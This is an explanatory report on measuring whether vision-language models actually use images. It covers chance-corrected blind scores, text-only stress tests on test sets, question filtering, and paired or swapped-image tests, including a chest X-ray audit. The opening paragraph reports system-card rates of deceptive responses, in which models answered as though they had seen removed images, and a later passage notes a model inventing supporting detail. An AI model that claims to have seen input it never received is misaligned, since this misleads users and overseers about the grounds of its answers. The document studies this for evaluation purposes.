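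OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 reports a test on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, with the images removed. OpenAI classified 9% of the responses from GPT-5's reasoning version as deceptive, compared with 87% for the earlier model o3. The 9% rate does not contradict the rate above 60% on Phantom-0, because the questions, prompts and definition of failure were all different. A mirage rate therefore needs to be reported with its exact question set, prompt and judge, and models can be compared only when all three are the same.

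How often a model answers without the image is also a poor guide to how much images improve its accuracy. Across the multiple-choice questions in the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the correlation between the two was −0.07. The correlation was stronger across the whole set of questions, but this came mostly from differences between question formats. Models more often said they needed the image for questions about documents, where the image holds most of the answer, and often answered multiple-choice exam questions without it.

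### The mirage score and the problem of chance

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on six benchmarks. Three were medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM) and three were general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME). For each pair of model and benchmark they calculated

mirage score = B / F,

where B is the blind accuracy and F the accuracy with images. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end. In The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw*, a 2026 news report on the study, this became the statement that images contributed only the remaining 20% to 30% of performance.

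That reading does not follow, because the mirage score counts lucky guesses as correct answers. A model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with images and 50% without them has a mirage score of 0.50 / 0.70 = 0.71, even though it could have got that 50% by guessing at random.

A correction follows from a simple model of guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share s of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing right. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)c, which gives s = (accuracy − c) / (1 − c). Dividing the blind s by the with-image s cancels the term 1 − c and leaves

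corrected retention = (B − c) / (F − c).

For the yes-or-no example, this is (0.50 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 0, so the model did no better than guessing without the image. With the same two scores on four-option questions, the result would be (0.50 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.25) = 0.56. The mirage score is 0.71 in both cases.

Ye and colleagues applied this correction to the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The first three columns are percentages, and chance is the average of 1/k across questions, where k is the number of options in each question.

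| Benchmark | With image | Blind | Chance | B / F | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3 | 40.9 | 37.7 | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse, multiple choice | 46.5 | 39.4 | 26.0 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMVP | 66.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| MMStar | 55.4 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| HallusionBench, as yes-or-no | 59.8 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 0.79 | −0.26 |
| HallusionBench, as free-form | 59.8 | 47.5 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

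BLINK (visual perception) and MathVerse (math problems with diagrams) differ in how answerable they are from text, but the difference appears only after chance is subtracted. The choice of c matters a lot for HallusionBench. Its questions can be treated as free-form, which sets c to 0, but they have only two possible answers, so 50% is more sensible.

Correcting for chance makes the ratio more uncertain. On MMVP's 300 questions, the 95% interval runs from −0.42 to 0.34, so the result of zero does not rule out some help from the text. The ratio becomes useless when F is close to chance. On one set of multiple-choice questions, where chance was 26.8%, InternVL3-9B scored 29.4% with images and 20.5% without, giving a corrected ratio of −2.44 with an interval from −18 to 6.5. Gemma-3 scored below chance even with images, which leaves the ratio undefined. In such cases the difference F − B is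 more informative.

When the number of options varies, the evaluator can also correct for guessing on each question separately. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on audiovisual art, gives 1 point for a correct answer and −1/(k − 1) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. A wrong answer loses 1 point with two options and a third of a point with four, and random guessing averages zero in both cases. This weights questions differently from the pooled formula, so the two methods can give different scores on such a benchmark.

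Random guessing may also be the wrong baseline. Suppose Yes is the correct answer to 65% of the questions in a yes-or-no test, and a model scores 80% with images and 65% without them, where it always answers Yes. Its corrected retention is 0.50 if c is 50%, the score expected from random guessing, but zero if c is 65%, the score of the best constant answer. The second figure removes the benefit of the uneven answer key. An evaluator should report both figures or use balanced accuracy.

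### Does the text contribute more than the image?

Asadi and colleagues report that, for every model and benchmark they tested, accuracy without images (B) was greater than the accuracy gained by adding them (F − B, where F is accuracy with images). This is equivalent to a mirage score above 0.5. If a model without images guesses at random among k options, B is 1/k, and the condition holds whenever F is below 2/k. For yes-or-no questions, 2/k is 100%, so a model that is right 99% of the time with images and guesses at random without them would still meet the condition. The version of VQA-RAD used in the study consists of 430 yes-or-no questions, so the claim is almost uninformative there.

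Meeting the condition is more informative on questions with four or five options, where guessing alone would meet it only if F were below 50% (four options) or 40% (five). The next table applies the correction to the counts that Asadi and colleagues published for three of the models, assuming chance accuracy of 25% for MMMU-Pro and 20% for MedXpertQA-MM.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Blind | B / F | Corrected |
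|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

The text clearly helps, since every blind score is well above chance. But after correction, the models keep only about a third to two thirds of their accuracy, and just three of the six values exceed one half. One uncorrected value is also below one half, contrary to the claim about every pair. Gemini 3 Pro also keeps less than half of its uncorrected accuracy on MicroVQA, where it answered 335 of 1,042 questions correctly blind (32.1%) and scored 68.8% with images. The blind counts come from later in the study, when the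 researchers filtered the benchmarks, so they may be from a different run than the main comparison. If so, the blind scores vary enough between runs to change the conclusion.

### A blind test of a newer model

Few results exist for models from the second half of 2026, but *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes a blind run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark has 522 questions that people can answer by glancing at an image or video, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. The model writes its own answer, and another model checks whether it meets every criterion on a list.

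GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them, so its uncorrected mirage score is 0.12. The blind score was 2.4% for images and 11.7% for videos. The model answered only 4 questions correctly in all three blind attempts. Most of its correct blind answers were to questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and invented supporting detail. Guo and colleagues reasonably attribute these successes to guessing.

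The new benchmark excludes specialist knowledge, offers no answer options and keeps only 15% of the questions originally written for it. Each of these could lower any model's blind score, so the contrast with the 70% to 80% found by Asadi and colleagues is not evidence that newer models rely less on text. The result does show that a strong language model cannot answer most visual questions from the text alone when the text gives few clues to the answer.

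### When the image is present

A blind test measures what a model does without the image, which may differ from what it does with the image. One task in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* asks for the maximum flow through a network, given as a table of numbers, a drawing or both. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% with the table alone, 95.3% with both and 73.4% with the drawing alone. It could solve most of the problems from the drawing, but subtracting the text-only score from the full score would suggest that the drawing contributed nothing. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 81.3%, 62.5% and 39.1% respectively, so adding a drawing it did not need lowered its accuracy by almost 19 points.

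The difference F − B also shows only the net change. Suppose a model scores 50% blind and 70% with images on 100 questions. It may have kept all 50 of its correct answers and gained 20 more, or it may have lost 15 and gained 35. In the second case, the images changed at least 50 answers. Evaluators should therefore publish how many questions the model got right in both runs, in only one and in neither.

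Even these counts do not show why a model gave a particular answer. A model that gives the same correct answer with and without the image may have used the image when it was available or ignored it, which is why Ben-Levi and colleagues treat their mirage label as a proxy. A changed answer is also ambiguous, because removing the image can change how the model approaches the task. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,896 reasoning tokens per question with the images and videos, and 1,046 without them.

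GPT-6 Astra could answer few of the questions without the images and videos, but it still failed on 46% of them when it had both, while people failed on 7%. A low blind score shows that the questions need visual evidence, but not whether a model's answers follow that evidence. To test that, the evaluator has to leave an image in the prompt and change what it shows.

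## Checking a test set for questions that need no image

A blind test shows what one model can answer without the images. Benchmark designers and evaluators need to know how much any model could answer that way, whether from existing knowledge or from patterns learned from the benchmark itself. CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations and depth, includes questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one. A model would not know this pattern from general knowledge, but it could learn it by training on similar questions.

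A model can get practice for a test without seeing the test itself. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions they generated by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos, and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them. Testing only the original model without the videos would have missed most of this weakness in the benchmark.

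### Training a text-only model on the test set

To find such regularities before a benchmark's release, Brown and colleagues propose training a text-only model on the test questions themselves. Their Test-set Stress-Test has five steps:

1. Split the questions at random into five groups, called folds.
2. Fine-tune a text-only language model, here Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of the folds.
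3. Score the model on the fifth fold. The score is the probability it gives to the correct option or, for numerical questions, a measure of how close its answer is.
4. Repeat until every fold has been the held-out one, then average the scores over all questions.
5. Subtract the zero-shot score, which is what the same model scored before fine-tuning.

The model that scores each question did not train on it, so memorizing individual answers does not help. The subtraction separates what the model learned on the test set from what it had learned earlier. The gains below were calculated from unrounded scores.

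| Benchmark | Zero-shot score | Held-out score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU, multiple choice | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The two large gains are on benchmarks that use templates to generate questions. On MMMU the model gained nothing by this measure, and 5.4 points when the researchers counted only whether its top choice was correct. But GPT-4o scored 52.3% blind on the same questions, so a designer who looked only at the gain would be wrong to conclude that MMMU needs its images. A blind score alone can also mislead, so a designer needs both numbers. Before training, Qwen2-7B scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5), but training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on the VSI-Bench questions.

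A small gain does not prove that a benchmark has no learnable cues, because a stronger model might find more. The gain also depends on details of the procedure, and on CV-Bench it varied from about 13 to 18 points between runs. Random folds can put questions about the same scene in both the training and test data, which lets the model use facts it learned about that scene. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions in the same fold, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The full procedure is fast, taking 36 minutes on one H200 GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

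To see which cues matter, they also trained a random forest, a simpler model that combines many decision trees, on features such as the kind of object in the question. For questions about an object's size, it relied almost entirely on the average size of that kind of object in the training folds. That average is nearly always a good answer for dishwashers, which average 90.4 cm in VSI-Bench with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm, but not for ceiling lights, which average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm. Designers must compute such features without using the held-out question's answer. They can check this by shuffling the held-out answers. If any feature changes, the answer has leaked into it.

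### Comparing pruning with random removal

A designer can also use the held-out scores to find individual questions that might be worth removing. But removing any large group of questions can change a model's scores, so Brown and colleagues compared removing these questions with removing the same number at random. They measured the gap between a model's scores with and without the visual input.

Filters written by hand for each question type, based on answer statistics, removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench. The fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with them fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The gap between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. Automatic pruning within each question type, based on the random forest's scores, produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

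The benefit depended on the model. The gap grew by 6.8 points for Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial reasoning in video, and by 2.2 points for InternVL3-9B. It changed by less than one point for four other models. Cambrian-S and InternVL3-9B had the highest original blind scores, which fits the idea that pruning matters most for models that have learned the regularities.

On MMMU, Brown and colleagues removed the 100 questions with the largest individual gains from training. The gap for one model rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 that 1,000 random removals produced. There was so little to learn from MMMU's text that pruning by these gains did no better than removing questions at random.

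Pruning also changes what a benchmark measures. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. Which questions are removed also depends on the diagnostic. In one comparison, the language model selected 200 questions for removal and the random forest selected 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists.

### The text-only model that topped ReXVQA

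If a benchmark has a separate training set, an auditor can train on that instead. Asadi and colleagues did this with ReXVQA, which has about 696,000 four-option questions on chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the training questions without the X-rays. On the held-out test, the fine-tuned model outscored all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test answers in pretraining.

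The wording of ReXVQA's questions and options predicts the answers so well that a model can score highly without any ability to read X-rays.

This result, like that of any text-only control, is much weaker evidence about the other models. The text-only model had been trained on 100,000 questions in the benchmark's style, while the radiologists, and perhaps the other models, had no such practice. The multimodal models' lower scores suggest that they used the text less fully, but do not establish how much each model relied on the X-rays.

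### Cues in the answer options

Sometimes the options alone are enough to identify the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 7,706 questions from six medical image benchmarks and showed models different parts of each one. The table gives the average accuracy of 13 configurations of open models.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
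| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Nothing (random guessing) | about 22% |

After correction for chance, the models kept about 79% of their accuracy without the image and 19% with the options alone. Training again revealed more than prompting did. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on answer options and details such as their length and the name of the dataset. It scored 38.1% on 3,743 held-out questions. Its best score was 57.8%, on MedThinkVQA, and its worst was 26.5%, on MedXpertQA-MM. Guessing would score 20% on either dataset.

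The length of an answer option may hint that it is correct. The correct option was the single longest in 38.5% of questions in MedThinkVQA and 32.1% in JAMA's Clinical Challenge, compared with 20% and 25% expected by chance. Across all six benchmarks, it was the single longest in 21.6% of questions, which is about what chance would produce, so this is a problem with particular datasets.

Wang and colleagues tested whether models use such cues by having GPT-5.4 lengthen one or two wrong options in 306 questions without changing the correct one. Average accuracy fell by 6.58 percentage points across 17 model configurations. They also removed other cues in two sets of 101 questions. Accuracy fell by 3.50 points after they rewrote wrong options that stood out because of words such as "always" or "only", and by 4.77 points after they edited options so that the correct one no longer stood out for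 its wording about place, direction or source.

After the length edits, models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the unedited wrong options 2.87 points less often. This rules out general confusion, but the added medical detail may have made the longer options more plausible. The researchers therefore also shortened the correct option and left the others unchanged. When models saw only the options, they chose the correct one 6.79 points less often. Shortening can remove detail too, so length probably explains part of the 6.58-point drop but perhaps not all of it. The effect varied by model. MedGemma-27B lost 9.3 points and GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, which is within sampling error.

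A text-only check cannot find cues inside the image. In 65 questions, writing visible in the image gave away or nearly gave away the answer. The researchers also erased arrows, circles and similar marks pointing to the relevant finding from the images in another 200 questions. This lowered GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy by 3.55 points but hardly changed GPT-5.4's. Such marks are a flaw only when the model is supposed to find the abnormality itself, not when the question asks what the arrow points to.

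### Sorting questions one by one

A benchmark's designer cannot tell from its overall score which questions to fix. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, sort questions into four types according to which parts people need in order to answer. People always see the answer options.

| Type | What is enough to answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Textual-dominant | The question, but not the image | The color of a sidewalk |
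| Visual-dominant | The image, but not the question | The type of shoes a man is wearing |
| Redundant | Either one | The capital of Wyoming, with a map highlighting the state |
| Synergistic | Only both together | The color of the chair next to the blue couch |

Researchers labeled 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Five people answered each question without the image, and five answered it without the question's text. If at least three of the five were right, they counted the remaining input as sufficient.

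Lucky guesses can satisfy this rule. If all five people guessed independently among four options, at least three would be right 10% of the time. With two options, which some of the questions have, this would happen half the time, so the labels probably overstate how many two-option questions people can answer from one input.

Zhang and colleagues then built a method that predicts the type without human help. It uses the answers of 14 models, each tested with and without the image and the question, and an estimate of how much information each input carries about the answer. Its prediction matched the human label for 61.3% of questions on average, compared with 55.8% for the best earlier method and 41.5% for a simple comparison of the models' scores. On MMMU, the simple comparison (50.3%) came close to the new method (54.8%).

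Almost four in ten of the method's labels are wrong, so it is too unreliable to delete questions automatically, but it could help reviewers decide which questions to check first. Its results also depend on the models in the pool. For example, if those models read molecular diagrams poorly, the method may overestimate how often a question needs both inputs.

### Deleting questions that models answer blind

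The simplest remedy is to delete questions that models can answer without the image, and benchmarks differ in how many correct answers it takes to remove one. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) introduced MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions from existing benchmarks. Eight language models first tried the candidate questions without the images, and any question that more than two answered correctly was discarded. Human reviewers then chose the final set. The problem was large in ScienceQA, a science benchmark, where 57.2% of the questions could be answered without the images by at least six of the eight models.

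In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave four text-only models ten tries each at every MMMU question. They removed a question if at least three of the models each answered it correctly more than five times. They sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions. Experts later dropped 70 of these and increased the usual number of options from four to ten.

Asadi and colleagues proposed a stricter filter, B-Clean, for comparing a particular group of models. Each model first answers the questions without the images, and the evaluator deletes every question that at least one model got right. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images.

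These rules differ greatly in how many questions they would delete because of lucky guesses. The table assumes four answer options, no useful cues in the text and models that guess independently.

| Filter | Correct blind answers needed to delete a question | Share deleted by luck |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | At least 3 of 8 models | 32% |
| MMMU-Pro | At least 3 of 4 models, each in more than 5 of 10 tries | Under 0.01% |
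| B-Clean with three models | At least 1 of 3 models | 58% |

For MMMU-Pro, the share of questions deleted through lucky guesses would rise to 5% if each model repeated its first guess in all ten tries. B-Clean keeps a question only if all three models get it wrong. If they guess at random, the probability of this is (3/4)³, or 42%, with four options and (4/5)³, or 51%, with five. Guessing alone would therefore delete 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions. The loss grows with the number of models, and ten random guessers would delete 94% of four-option questions.

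Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean with GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It deleted 75.3% of the questions in the four-option version of MMMU-Pro, and 74.3% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77.0% in MicroVQA, which both have five options. These shares are well above what guessing would produce, but they are not the shares of questions whose answers can be worked out from the text.

A rough estimate assumes that at least one model can answer a share s of the questions from the text without guessing, and that all three guess independently on the rest. The deleted share of MMMU-Pro would then be s + 0.58(1 − s). Setting this equal to 75.3% gives an s of about 41%, so lucky guesses would account for another 34% of the benchmark. The same calculation gives an s of about 50% for MedXpertQA-MM and 55% for MicroVQA. If the models tend to make the same guesses, lucky guesses account for fewer deletions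 and s is higher.

### Why filtered scores can fall below chance

B-Clean keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that cannot read the image and repeats its earlier guess will therefore be wrong again. If it repeated that guess half the time and made a new random guess otherwise, it would score 10% on five-option questions, compared with 20% for random guessing alone.

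Something similar may have happened on MicroVQA. After filtering, GPT-5.1's score with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell to 22.1% and Gemini 3 Pro to 23.2%. The filter removed questions that models had guessed correctly along with those they had answered from the text, and it may have left the hardest images, so these scores don't show that the models can barely use images.

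Wang and colleagues' benchmark, also called MedQA-MM, shows a similar pattern. They selected 1,000 of 4,432 candidate questions for difficulty and dependence on the image, after removing or repairing questions with shortcuts. Models scored 5.21% on the selected questions without the images, far below chance, and 26.59% with the full input. When experts examined 70 wrong answers, they attributed 29 mainly to faulty questions or data. Filtering could make such faults more common, because a sensible answer to a question with a wrong answer key is marked wrong, so the question tends to survive.

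Filtering also puts the models used for it at a disadvantage against models added later. Suppose two equally capable models, A and B, take a four-option benchmark whose text contains no cues. Each can read 60% of the images and repeats its text-only guess on the rest, so each scores 70%. Deleting every question that A got right without the images removes A's lucky guesses and lowers its score to 60%, while B, whose guesses were unrelated to A's, still scores 70%. For this reason, Asadi and colleagues warn against comparing the B-Clean scores of models that took part in the filtering with those of models that did not.

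Even among the participants, small differences should be interpreted cautiously. Model rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks after B-Clean, and Asadi and colleagues see this as a sign that text-based answers had inflated the original rankings. However, both new leads are small enough to be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by about five questions out of 428 on MMMU-Pro, and GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini 2.5 Pro by about ten out of 514 on MedXpertQA-MM.

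Filters also go out of date. Yue and colleagues filtered MMMU-Pro with text-only models from 2024, but GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models could still answer nearly half the questions in its four-option version without the images. A benchmark's creators should report which models they filtered with and when, and later users should run a new test without the images.

### Rewriting questions and rebalancing answers

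Rewriting a question can remove a cue and keep the image, which matters in medicine because good test images are scarce. The MMStar paper suggests replacing "What is the capital of Nebraska?" with a question about the capital of the area highlighted on the map. The model then has to identify the state from the picture, though it still needs to know the capital.

Expert review takes the most effort. Reviewers checked 150 of the option edits made for MedQA-MM and judged 142 to be medically valid. With an error rate of about 5%, automatic drafting is useful, but the drafts still need to be checked before they are used in an important benchmark.

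Rebalancing keeps the wording of the questions but changes how often each answer is correct. For example, CV-Bench could include images in which the books are farther away, and VSI-Bench could include more kinds of objects whose sizes vary. This reduces regularities in the test set, but a model can still answer from facts learned in training, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, unless designers can find enough unusual examples.

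Yes and No answers have to be balanced for each question, not just across the whole test. Suppose a benchmark asks about edema on 100 X-rays that all show it, and about fractures on 100 that show none. Half the correct answers are Yes and half are No, but the question alone determines every answer. The designer needs X-rays with and without the finding for both questions.

Any of these changes can also introduce a new cue. If an editor lengthens a wrong option in every question, a model can learn that the longest option is never correct. Designers therefore need to repeat the text-only training on the revised test set. Brown and colleagues recommend this but had not yet done it for their pruned version of VSI-Bench.

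## Swapping the image and keeping the question

A swap test keeps the question and replaces the image with another ordinary one. It measures input reliance more directly than a blind test because the model still has an image to read. Lotfinia and colleagues saw the difference when they replaced every X-ray in their study with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three models that do use X-rays, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B, then said No whenever they answered a question about a finding. Their accuracy equaled the share of those answered questions for which No was correct. For 1,562 of the cat photographs, Gemma-4-26B replied that it could not answer because there was no chest. These responses are reasonable when the X-ray is missing, but they don't show whether a model's answer would change with the finding in a real X-ray.

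### One question, two images, two answers

The simplest swap test uses pairs of images for which the same question has different answers. For an early dataset, *Yin and Yang* (2015), people edited clipart scenes until the answer to a yes-or-no question reversed. Photographs were harder to edit at the time, so Goyal, Khot and colleagues searched for existing ones to build VQA v2 (*Making the V in VQA Matter*, 2016). They showed workers the 24 photographs most similar to the original and asked them to pick one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", the new photograph had to contain a woman. Ten other people then answered the question about the new photograph.

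The workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, often because the usual answer has few exceptions (most bananas are yellow). For about 9% of the questions, the most common answer for the new photograph was the same as for the original. Even so, the score of a network given only the questions fell from 48.21% on the original dataset to 41.40% on the balanced one.

The fall is modest partly because VQA v2 scores each image separately, so a model that gives the same answer for both images in a pair can still be right about one. If a point required both answers to be right, that model would score zero, and random guessing between two options would score 25%.

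*NaturalBench* (2024) combines two images with two questions so that changing either the image or the question changes the correct answer. The table gives percentages for three ways of scoring the same answers.

| | Each answer separately | Both images for a question | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 68.9 | 39.6 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o | 81.6 | 64.4 | 39.6 |
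| OpenAI o3 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 55.1 |
| People | 97.5 | 94.6 | 92.1 |

GPT-3.5, which received no images, stayed at chance on the four-way score even after training on half of the benchmark's questions and answers. The models in the table are old, but their results illustrate how much separate scoring can hide.

A model that fails a pair may still have used the images. *NaturalBench* tests this by comparing the probabilities that a model gives to each answer and adjusting the cutoff so that the model must answer differently for the two images. LLaVA-1.5 then answered correctly for both images in 86.2% of pairs, up from 38.6%, and GPT-4o in 94.0%, up from 65.0%. The adjustment raises the chance rate from 25% to 50%, but both scores are far above that. In most of the pairs they had failed, the images had moved the probabilities in the right direction, but too little to overcome the model's preference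 for one answer. The adjustment is useful only for diagnosis, because a user with a single image cannot apply it.

### Reading a pair score

Sepehri, Fabian and colleagues (2024), in *MediConfusion*, applied pair scoring to 176 pairs of radiology images, with one two-option question per pair. They also report how often a model gives the same answer to both images. The three figures are linked. A repeated answer is right for exactly one image, so if the model always chooses one of the two options,

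individual accuracy = share of pairs fully correct + ½ × share of pairs with a repeated answer.

GPT-4o's individual accuracy was 18.75% + ½ × 75.00% = 56.25%. It answered correctly for both images in 33 pairs, gave the same answer for both in 132, and was wrong on both in 11. LLaVA-Med, under one method of reading its answers, was right on 49.7% of individual images but did not get both images right in any pair.

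The choice of image pairs limits what these scores can show about a model's reliance on text. Sepehri and colleagues chose images that a general image encoder represents as clearly different but BiomedCLIP, a medical one, represents as nearly identical. A model may give the same answer for both images because it cannot tell them apart, even if it is using them. Pair scoring removes the benefit of repeating an answer, but it doesn't show why the model repeated it.

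A model can also repeat fewer answers without becoming more accurate. *DoubleTake* (Patel and Patel, 2026) had GPT-4o compare each image with three reference images, then examine both images of a pair together if its answers for them matched or were uncertain. Correct pairs rose from 33 to 49 and repeated answers fell from 132 to 87. But the remaining pairs, with two wrong answers or an abstention, rose from 11 to 40, and individual accuracy fell from 56.25% to 55.11%. Many of the answers that newly differed within a pair were wrong. The extra step also relied on knowing which images formed a pair, which a radiologist's assistant would not know.

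### Choosing the second image

Two photographs of different scenes differ in many ways besides the one being tested. In earlier paired benchmarks, the two images differ in 97% of their pixels on average, according to *CompoSET* (2026), which instead pairs each image with a copy that has a single element changed. *TwinPast* (2026) does something similar with 350 pairs of videos, each pair sharing at least its last five seconds. A model that receives only the last four seconds gets the same frames for both videos, so it cannot reliably answer both correctly.

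An edited image can still contain other visual cues to the old answer. Lan and colleagues used Gemini 3 to replace the object named in a question, such as a baseball glove in a photograph of a game, with an unrelated one. The correct answer became No, but six models still said Yes 27% to 63% of the time. Without any image, the models had little preference for either answer, but the edited images pushed them toward Yes. The errors therefore probably came mostly from the surrounding scene rather than the question. The models failed to check for the object, but these errors aren't good evidence of a text-only shortcut.

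A drop in accuracy after a swap can be misleading too. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, took 40 multiple-choice questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* benchmark and replaced each image with one that made a wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on learned associations between images and answers, but acknowledge that the new images may be harder.

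The same numbers are evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its original answers, which could match the new correct option only on the 16.7% of questions it had originally answered wrong. It scored 51.7%, so it must have switched to the new correct answer on at least 35% of the questions. Reporting how often a model got both versions right would have been more informative than reporting the drop in score.

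### The chest X-ray audit

Lotfinia and colleagues used image swaps as the main test in their audit of eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Five systems were multimodal models, two were text-only controls, and one was a vision-only reference that does not process the question. The vision-only system applies a simple classifier for each finding to features from RAD-DINO, an image encoder trained on X-rays.

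The questions came in three blocks. The first has 452 questions about marked findings. The second has 1,400 questions with mixed answers, covering 50 positive and 50 negative cases for each of 13 findings, plus 100 normal X-rays. The third has 696 questions that ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray. The swap results use the 1,852 questions in the first two blocks, which ask whether a finding is present.

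For each question, the researchers replaced the X-ray twice with one from another patient:

- **Same-label swap:** the new X-ray has the same status for the finding, so the correct answer stays the same.
- **Opposite-label swap:** the new X-ray has the opposite status, so the correct answer reverses.

They then calculated three rates, using only questions that the system had answered correctly with the original X-ray:

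- **Unrelated-image answer rate (UAR):** the percentage of answers that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- **Opposite-label flip rate (OFR):** the percentage of answers that change after an opposite-label swap.
- **Swap specificity premium (SSP):** OFR − (100 − UAR).

MedGemma-1.5-4B has a UAR of 76.1 and an OFR of 53.5. It changed 23.9% of its correct answers (100 − 76.1) when only the patient changed, and 53.5% when the finding's status changed too. Its SSP is 53.5 − 23.9 = 29.6.

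The premium (SSP) can also be calculated from accuracy. Each question has two replacement X-rays, one with the finding and one without it. MedGemma-1.5-4B was right on 76.1% of the same-label replacements and 53.5% of the opposite-label ones, an average of 64.8%. SSP is twice the difference between this average and 50%, or 2 × (64.8 − 50) = 29.6. A system that always gives the same answer is right on exactly half the replacements, so its SSP is zero even if that answer is correct for most of the original benchmark.

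| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Category | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image | 72.2 (1,852 questions only) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image | 68.8 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image | 65.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable | 46.6 |
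| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image | 47.9 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image | 40.7 |

Gemma-4-26B's SSP differs slightly from the formula's value because the researchers calculated it only on cases the model answered in all three conditions.

A system counts as using the image if its SSP is positive and the 95% interval excludes zero. It counts as ignoring the image if no correct answer changes under either swap, and as unstable otherwise. Lotfinia and colleagues fixed this rule before they ran the opposite-label swap. Each system stayed in the same category on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, a dataset from another hospital.

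The threshold for "uses image" is low, since the four systems in that category still kept 40% to 52% of their correct answers after the opposite-label swap made them all wrong. How often they changed their answers also depended on the finding. They changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation, but three of the four changed only 2% to 6% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

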